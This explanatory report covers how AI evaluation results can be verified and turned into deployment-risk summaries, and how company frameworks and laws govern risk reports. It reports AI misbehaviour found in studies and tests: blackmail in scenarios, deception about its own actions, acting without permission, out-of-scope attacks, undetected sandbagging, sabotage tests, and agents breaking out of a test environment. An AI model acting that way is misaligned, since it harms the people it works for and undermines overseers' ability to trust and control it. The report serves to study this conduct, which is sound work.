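If a developer publishes a file's hash before a run, it can later prove that nobody has changed the file since. The developer in the invented example could have posted the hash of its plan on a public site on 13 September without revealing the plan. After the run, it could have released the plan, and anyone could have computed the plan's hash and compared it with the posted one. A match would show that the developer hadn't moved its 50% limit after the run, but not that 50% is a sensible limit. As with pre-registration, a match also wouldn't rule out a secret test beforehand.

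If the hashed file contains only a whole percentage, a reader can find it by hashing all 101 possibilities. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this, but the developer must later reveal the string with the plan so that readers can check the hash. The developer could cheat by posting the hashes of three plans, with limits of 45%, 50% and 55%, and later revealing only the convenient one. A log of all the developer's entries, each with the identifier of its run, would show that the other two existed.

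A hash on a web page doesn't protect against someone who can edit the page, because they can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. For each file, the download page for AuraOne's manifest package lists a hash, a signed statement of which code repository and automated workflow published the file, and the number of an entry in the public log of Sigstore, a signing service. A reader can therefore be fairly sure where the file came from. A signed manifest would similarly make it hard for the developer to disown the entry "internet blocked", but the entry could still be wrong.

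### Attestations

Someone has to examine a withheld file to judge its quality. Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if its report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has received the detail, and if that party provides a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend including the statement in the report.

How much such a statement proves depends on what the signatory did. "We received the 100 task files" proves only that the files were delivered. A signatory who picks 20 tasks at random and tests each one provides much stronger evidence. If 10 of the 100 tasks were faulty, the sample would contain at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only two were faulty, the sample would miss both almost two times in three. The developer can prepare for this check by publishing a separate hash for each task before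 the run, so that it can't replace a bad task with a better one after learning which 20 the signatory has picked.

The attestation should therefore name the signatory, list what they saw and what they were refused, and describe their checks. It should also separate facts from judgements. For example, an institute might confirm that the developer's 205 passes are genuine but disagree that the threshold is ruled out.

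### Held-out tasks and gated data

ISED suggests using the unpublished part of a test as a control. Suppose the developer publishes 60 of its tasks, chosen at random, and an outside body keeps the other 40. A year later, a new model solves 70% of attempts on the public tasks and 45% on the private ones. If the results vary between tasks as much as before, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.35²/60 + 0.35²/40) = 0.071, or 7.1 points.

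The 25-point gap is about 3.5 times as large, which is strong evidence that the model benefited from seeing the public tasks or similar ones. The 45% is the better estimate of its ability, but with only 40 tasks its interval extends almost 11 points in each direction.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that companies give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on a wider range of models while keeping the tasks private. This would make results from different companies easier to compare. An outside organisation also has less reason to favour one model, though it can't fix a flawed test.

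With a gated dataset, the owner decides who gets access and on what conditions. This lets more people check the test than a single attestation does, though gating alone proves nothing about the test. ISED would allow gated access to dangerous material in limited cases, for carefully vetted people with a legitimate need. Someone has to process the applications, and one careless recipient can make the whole dataset permanently public.

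### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

When an evaluator runs a private test on a hosted model, the test is no longer private, because the developer's servers receive every question. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers both have secrets to protect, and that current methods protect the evaluator's particularly poorly.

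Secure hardware can address this. Some chips can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read, and sign a statement containing the program's hash. The developer loads its encrypted weights, the evaluator loads its encrypted tasks, and only the agreed output leaves the machine. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated this in *Attestable Audits* (2025) by running standard tests on the open model Llama 3.1. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of protection slowed most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%. Setting up an agent evaluation would take more work, because the practice servers and tools would also have to run inside the protected environment.

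The signed statement proves that a particular program produced the result from particular files, as long as the chip's maker is trustworthy and nobody has found a way around the protection. It doesn't prove that the weights belong to the product on sale, unless someone has recorded the product's hash. If only the score leaves the machine, nobody can read the transcripts. In the invented evaluation, secure hardware would have certified a score of 44.0%, which counted the 15 passes that used the leaked answer file.

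A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It shows mathematically that a computation used weights matching a published commitment and gave a certain output, without revealing the weights. However, it takes far more computing time. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. The invented evaluation allows 500 attempts of 200 steps, or 100,000 model calls. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 25,000 hours, nearly three years on one machine. For now, this method suits short question-and-answer tests of small models much better than agent evaluations.

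### Who counts as independent

Outsiders can trust an attestation only as far as the signatory was free to write an unfavourable one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal balance of power between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules. The main attempt to write such rules is AEF-1, a standard and checklist published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, gives the date on its *Governance* page.

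AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in these requirements. The checklist asks whether staff simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor, which misses people who have just left and people with a job offer. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He learned this from METR's own disclosures, so readers could find it there, but not in the checklist answer. He also notes that the rule against control doesn't expressly cover competitors, and that the evaluator only has to disclose a competitor's ownership stake.

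The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily add a similar period. A ban on these companies' former employees would be harder to justify, since they often know where to look for problems.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control, to receive no payment that depends on their findings, and to have the same access as the senior employees who assess risk. They would allow only time-limited redactions, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

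Anthropic's arrangements meet these conditions to different degrees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
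- The third adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have it, although customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. Its findings may be sound, but a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. An attestation should therefore state who had the final say over publication.

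Money and future access can influence even an evaluator with full publication rights. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it has received model access and tokens from AI companies, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, though a company could still deny future access to an evaluator that criticized it.

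Governments have started to intervene. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California enacted two laws in September 2026, one to set standards for independent verification organisations and one to create a registry of evaluators. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

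### Does secrecy protect weak work?

A developer can give the same legitimate-sounding reasons for withholding a poor test as for withholding a good one. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Outside assessment doesn't automatically help. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

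*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a milder example from AI. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and only someone with access to both could have noticed.

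The case also supports the main reply to the objection, which is that an outsider with access and the right to publish can expose such differences. Another reply is that many signs of weak work are harmless to publish. A test with 12 tasks, no human check of the grader and no uncertainty interval is weak whatever the tasks contain, and a developer can't plausibly cite security as a reason to hide those facts.

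Neither reply works as well when the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations, and NDTV reports disagreements within its team. In such cases, one expert's reading is a poor substitute for the evidence. The Forum's letter calls for several evaluation organisations in each company, free to say where they disagree. For the invented evaluation, two institutes could each read the transcripts and publish their own count of legitimate passes. If their counts differed by more than a few, readers would know that the 205 depends on judgement, even without seeing the tasks.

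## From a research result to a deployment-risk summary

Suppose two institutes read every transcript in the invented evaluation and agree on the 205 legitimate solutions. They have then confirmed the research result that the model, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 41.0% of its attempts at 100 practice tasks, within fixed limits on tokens, time and money. A claim about the risk of releasing the model instead concerns the finished product with its safeguards, real networks with people defending them, and many users whose aims nobody knows. It is also a prediction, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model before most of those people have used it.

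A risk statement can be wrong even when the research result behind it is correct. A developer that writes "the model scored below our threshold, so the risk is low" makes several further assumptions that each need their own evidence.

### The steps between a score and a release

| Step | Question | Evidence | State in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to capability | Is this the best the model can do? | Transcripts, stronger scaffolds, larger budgets | Transcripts searched, one budget tried |
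| Capability to harm | Who could do what damage with it, and what else would they need? | Threat description from security experts, tests on realistic networks | Practice servers only |
| Tested model to product | How do the two differ? | The same tasks on both versions | No comparison |
| Safeguards | How often do they fail against someone determined? | Attacks by skilled testers, monitoring records | Planned but untested |
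| Users | How many people get access, and of what kind? | Sales plans, identity checks, past misuse | Unknown |
| Remaining risk | What harm is still likely, and how bad would it be? | All of the above, with incident reports | Not estimated |
| Decision | Is that acceptable? | A rule set beforehand, or a named person's judgement | The 50% rule covers only ability |

A low score may reflect weak elicitation, and the token budget alone can change the score substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute, working with the company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. The institute later showed that raising these budgets changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

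Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber test, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra takes 73.1 million tokens and costs $168. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, that run used more than 20 million. An evaluator using the invented developer's cap of 2 million tokens would almost certainly have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the test.

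The next step requires a description of how the ability could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two routes for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised action. The two routes need different safeguards. Identity checks may keep out malicious customers, but they would not stop an agent from attacking a server on its own initiative while working for an honest customer.

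Zero Energy also shows how much can separate a model's ability from actual harm. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but this uncertainty matters less than the differences between the test and a real attack. The test network was small and had no cloud services. It had automated protection but no security team to respond. A setup error also gave the models more access than the institute had intended. According to the institute, a real attacker would first have to get into a network, then avoid or outpace the people watching it.

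Safeguards need a test in which skilled people try to get past them. If a filter blocked 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real tries aren't independent. Providers can suspend an account after several blocked requests, but a trick that has worked once will often work again. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat safeguards across many different requests, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating them against the best-defended systems. A measured success rate for safeguards can therefore go out of date quickly, and it should be reported with the test date and a description of how hard the testers tried.

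We can use the number of users to convert a rate into an expected number of events. In another invented example, one million people use the product, one in 10,000 of them wants help with an attack, and each of those 100 people makes 20 requests a month. If 1% of the 2,000 requests get past the safeguards, the model works on 20 attacks a month. It would succeed in about eight of them if its success rate were 41%, and in 11 if it were 55%.

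Such a calculation helps show which inputs matter most. Raising the success rate from 41% to 55% would add about three successful attacks a month, while safeguards that let through 10% of requests instead of 1% would add more than 70. A developer that spends months refining its score and a week testing its filters should probably spend more of that time on the filters. The result is still too uncertain to publish as a forecast, because practice tasks aren't real attacks and every input is a guess.

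Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk means weighing the benefits, the alternatives and who would bear the harm. Holding a model back takes much less evidence than releasing it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Poor results in those two areas were enough to stop the release. To justify releasing the model, OpenAI would have needed good results on the same tests and also answers to the questions about safeguards and users.

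### Three real results and the claims they support

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as flattering users or helping with misuse. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) presents Anthropic's results. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI relaxed some of the external filters for these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests from simulated users when the system prompt encouraged it.

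Bowman and colleagues say they studied the models, not the products built on them. They warn that many of their findings won't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. A risk summary for ChatGPT that quoted the misuse results directly would probably overstate the danger.

The same exercise also contains errors in the other direction. The Anthropic team used a simple text-only scaffold that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Another part tested whether agents could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, which would make Claude look more dangerous. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own setup, which didn't preserve hidden reasoning between turns. Someone who read the scores as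 a safety ranking would have credited OpenAI's models with good behaviour when their low scores came at least partly from the setup.

Some percentages in research results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. In fictional scenarios designed to make harmful behaviour possible, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating such results as proof that models will do these things under certain prompts, not as a measure of which model is worse. A risk summary could cite the 9% as a reason to monitor agents, but multiplying it by the number of users would not give a meaningful estimate of real incidents.

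A test in which nothing bad happens is just as easy to overinterpret. Souly and colleagues tested AI research assistants and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. They describe the result for the snapshot as initial evidence against such a tendency, but note several limits. A model might sabotage research only when it predicts that nobody will catch it. They tried a limited set of scenarios and didn't test other routes to harm, such as planting flaws in code. The models may also have identified the scenarios as tests and behaved accordingly.

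The team measured whether the models suspected they were being tested. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as simulated much more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. With reasoning turned on, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is much weaker evidence because the team couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning. It is fair to report that the team observed no sabotage in these scenarios, but claiming that these models do not sabotage research would go well beyond the study.

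Before GPT-6 Astra was released, UK AISI tested it without its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed attacks on simulated software projects outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

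These figures come from a simulation in which no live system was at risk, and OpenAI intends its standard safeguards to block the behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the released product will attack anyone. The institute considers the main limitation that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. That could bias the rate either way, because the model might attack more freely if it believes nothing is real, or behave unusually well if it suspects a test. The institute concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such behaviour outside the simulation.

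A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In UK AISI's test, Astra completed attacks at more than four times Sol's rate. Both results can be right, because everyday programming and a hacking exercise are very different situations. OpenAI's figure is more useful to a company that wants help with routine code, and UK AISI's to one that plans to run security tests, so a summary that cited only one would mislead some readers.

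### Safety cases

A safety case, a format borrowed from safety-critical industries, is one way to open the whole chain of reasoning to criticism. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe as a chatbot doesn't show that it is safe with access to a company's servers.

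In 2024 the AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities, which it calls an "inability" argument. In 2025 it published an example of an argument that safeguards will prevent misuse. The invented developer's 50% rule is an inability argument, which is attractive because it needs no evidence about filters or users. If that argument fails, the developer has to argue from safeguards, and its 500 transcripts contain almost no evidence to support that case.

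Inability arguments also assume that the model was trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, but stresses that this finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI hasn't shown that the model does this unprompted. Still, a low score is less reassuring the more easily a model could hide its ability.

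In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful behaviour. The company calls the standard of a safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

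The proposal covers training against misbehaviour, containment and live monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, it also includes procedures for challenging the argument:

- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
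- Auditors get enough access to check the evidence.
- If a new finding could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment inside or outside the company. A safety case written to them would support the claim that OpenAI can continue training a model safely, not the separate claim that customers can use it safely. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before it reached outsiders. The company relies more on sandboxes during training, and more on the model's own alignment as the model gets wider access. A sandbox that held during training is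 therefore weak evidence about the safety of an agent working on a customer's computer.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation, will examine four of the argument's claims at OpenAI: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Separating the claims makes it easier to see where the argument is weak. For example, OpenAI's finding that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance already casts some doubt on the claim about detectability.

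A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If a safety case depends on five claims, and each has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The writers may also collect evidence for the conclusion they want. A dissent report should help with this, but its author works for the same company and may not want to delay a colleague's project.

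### What the summary has to contain

Few readers will work through a full safety case, so the deployment-risk summary gives its main claims and the evidence for each in a few pages. It needs:

- the system it covers, with its tools and intended users, and when the summary expires;
- the routes to harm it considers, and those it leaves out;
- each test result, with its interval and the rule for counting attempts;
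- the differences between the tested and the released system, and whether each probably makes the result too high or too low;
- the safeguard tests, with their dates, the testers' skill and effort, and how often they got through;
- evidence against the conclusion, including disagreement among the people who judged it;
- the remaining risk, the decision, who made it, and what would reverse it.

STREAM's criteria on interpretation would add how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

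Every statement about a test should include the identifier of its run, so that a reader who doubts a figure can find the manifest and the analysis bundle. Statements that don't come from a run are judgements or assumptions. The summary should name whoever made each judgement and label each assumption, because readers can mistake both for findings when they appear in the same paragraph.

### The summary for the invented evaluation

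The planned analysis gives a pass rate of 41.0%, with an interval whose upper end (47.9%) is below the threshold. The grader's raw pass rate of 44.0% doesn't rule out the threshold, because its interval extends to 50.9%. The finding therefore depends on the review that changed 15 passes to failures. The transcripts support that review, but only 11 more legitimate solutions would have reversed the conclusion.

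Before writing the summary, the developer checks whether the token limit lowered the score. It draws 40 of the 100 tasks at random and runs five new attempts at each, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, five times the original. It also raises the caps on steps, time and money fivefold, since attempts might otherwise hit those first. The run costs at most 200 × $200, or $40,000. In the original run, the model succeeded in 82 of 200 attempts at these tasks (41%). With the larger budget, it succeeds in 110 of 200 (55%), counted by the same rules.

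The gain of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between the two runs would be about 3.9 points if the budget had no effect. The interval around 55% is wide, from about 44% to 66%, because there are only 40 tasks. This result is far from ruling out that the model has reached the threshold, but doesn't show that it has.

The finding wouldn't hold even under the very cautious assumption that the larger budget doesn't help at all on the other 60 tasks, so the developer can't defend it by objecting that 40 tasks are too few to draw conclusions about all 100. The model would still have 110 solutions on the 40 tasks and its original 123 on the rest, for a total of 233 out of 500, or 46.6%. With the same standard error, the upper end would be 53.5%.

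A better objection is that the model met the rule the developer had fixed for a budget of 2 million tokens. The developer should report that planned result, but the plan is no reason to ignore the later, unflattering analysis, since plans are meant to protect readers from flattering ones. The threshold also concerns what the model can do, and an attacker can spend $200 as easily as $40.

The following summary is as much as these facts support. All its entries are invented.

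| Item | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The tests do not rule out the capability threshold, and do not show that the model has reached it. | Risk team's judgement |
| System covered | Model-x for general sale, with refusal training and input and output filters. Valid until further training, new tools or 31 March 2027. | Release plan |
| Routes to harm | Considered: a customer uses the model to break into servers. Not considered: the model attacks servers without a request. | Risk team's judgement |
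| Ability, planned test | 41.0%, upper end 47.9%: threshold ruled out. Before the review of false passes: 44.0%, upper end 50.9%, not ruled out. | Run cyb-0914-a |
| Ability, larger budget | On 40 random tasks, success rose from 41% to 55% with five times the budget. We do not know whether it would rise further. | Runs cyb-0914-a and cyb-0922-a |
| Tested model and product | We tested without safeguards, so the scores probably overstate what most customers can obtain. They may understate the ability of someone who gets past the safeguards, because removing refusal training can damage other skills. | No comparison run |
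| Safeguards | We have not tested them against people trying to get past them. | No run |
| Users | We expect about a million. We do not know how many would attempt misuse. | Assumption |
| Remaining risk | We cannot estimate it without safeguard tests. | Risk team's judgement |
| Recommendation | Apply the protective measures that the framework requires at the threshold. Do not begin general sale until outside testers have attacked the safeguards. | Head of risk |
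| Disagreement | One evaluator considers the planned test decisive and would treat the threshold as ruled out. | Signed note |

The table lists three kinds of missing evidence that a prose summary could easily omit. Nobody compared the tested model with the product, attacked the safeguards or examined attacks the model might start by itself. The recommendation follows mainly from these gaps. If outside testers had tried for two months to get past the filters and failed, the developer could reasonably have recommended release with the same 55% result. The hypothetical outside rerun described earlier, which scored 47.0%, would also get its own row.

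The developer has no basis for assuming that the two errors cancel out, even though the missing safeguards make the risk look too high and the small budget makes it look too low. It knows the size of the budget effect only up to 10 million tokens and does not know the size of the safeguard effect at all. The two effects may also apply to different people. Filters stop many casual users, while someone who can get past them is more likely to pay for a larger budget.

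### Who should write it

The researchers who ran the evaluation know its faults best. A separate team reading only the scores from the 2025 cross-test might never have learned that Anthropic's scaffold caused OpenAI's models to use their tools poorly. But researchers often know little about a company's customers or how well its filters work. They may also overestimate the importance of their test, especially after spending months on it.

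The British government divides the work between two bodies. After the Zero Energy test, UK AISI published what the models had done, and the National Cyber Security Centre explained what the results meant for organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Giving this kind of advice requires knowledge of real networks, which a testing institute may not have. The arrangement worked partly because UK AISI had published detailed caveats that the centre could repeat.

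Within a company, the people who decide whether to deploy a model usually also want to sell it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal advisory group recommend safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This separates advice from decision-making, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluators' caveats reach the leadership or the board committee.

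It is probably best for a separate risk team to write the summary and for the researchers to approve every sentence about their runs. Either group should be able to add a signed disagreement, and the person who decides on release should sign only the decision. A small developer without a separate team can at least ask someone who didn't work on the evaluation to write the case against release.

The researchers who approve a summary have to check it for omissions as well as errors. If the risk team in the invented example shortened its findings to "the planned test ruled out the threshold", the sentence would be accurate, but the researchers should refuse to sign it unless the summary also gave the result with the larger budget.

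## What company frameworks and laws require of risk reports

Real developers of advanced models have less freedom than the developer in the invented example, which decided for itself what to put in its deployment-risk summary. Most large developers have published a framework setting out what they will assess before a release, and the European Union, California and New York have added legal duties. None of these frameworks or laws gives the public enough information to rerun a test. They differ mainly in who sees the evidence and who can challenge the developer's interpretation of it.

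### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date at most 30 days before publication, plus internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already reported. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report.

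For each threat, the report describes the evaluations and their results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also list noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report.

The August 2026 report shows why that list is useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. An outsider reading capability scores would not have found it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so its previous documents couldn't have mentioned it.

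Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if it covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model crosses that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust didn't request one for the August report.

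The terms of a full review are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. In the public version of the report, Anthropic has to mark every redaction and try to give a brief reason, which can be legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or something else.

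Anthropic's policy no longer names the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced prespecified evaluations with a general case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because its best tests changed too often. In Version 3, it admits that it can't say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive. That is a reasonable description of the science, but it means no rule like the invented developer's 50% limit binds the company's overall finding.

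Anthropic (2026) discloses some of its own lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques. The current policy adds a third-party check, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures, but the check does not cover whether its risk judgements were right.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

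OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second version, from April 2025, sets a High and a Critical threshold in each area. Staff prepare reports on capabilities and safeguards for the internal advisory group, and OpenAI publishes a version of the findings when it releases the model. The company arranges outside tests when it considers them warranted and feasible. In August 2026 it began rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

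A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with chapters on model reporting and on advice from external experts. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same kinds of risk in December 2025. A reader has to check both of a company's documents before deciding that something is missing. For example, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is for cyberattacks, but its Frontier Compliance Framework covers them.

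The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For some abilities, such as speeding up AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. The framework commits the company to assessing its models, but not to giving outsiders the tasks or transcripts.

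### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

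Under the Code, a provider gives the AI Office a Model Report around the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the provider explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The provider must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

The Code requires more evidence than the company frameworks do. Each report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples give an official a good idea of what the tasks look like, but they are a poor check on the score. In the invented evaluation, five random transcripts out of 500 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of the 15 false passes. The AI Office would need about 70 transcripts for a 90% chance.

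The Code also comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. A provider has to use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or it has searched and found nobody suitable. The provider sends the evaluators' reports to the AI Office with the Model Report. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

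### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results, and states how far third-party evaluators were involved.

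Companies can answer that last item with "not at all". An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote. Companies can redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careless statement about this risk in a system card can have legal consequences.

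New York came closer to requiring a replicable record. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required large developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that modelled it on California's law, which has no such requirement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

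| Instrument | In force | Evidence about tests | Outside review | Enough to rerun a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Results and reasoning for each threat | Mandatory in one narrow case, or if the Trust asks | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025; under revision since August 2026 | Findings published at release, fuller internal reports | At the company's discretion | No |
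| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | September 2025 | Assessment against capability levels | At the company's discretion | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Methods, results and samples, for the AI Office | Required, with exceptions | Not for the public; the AI Office can request more |
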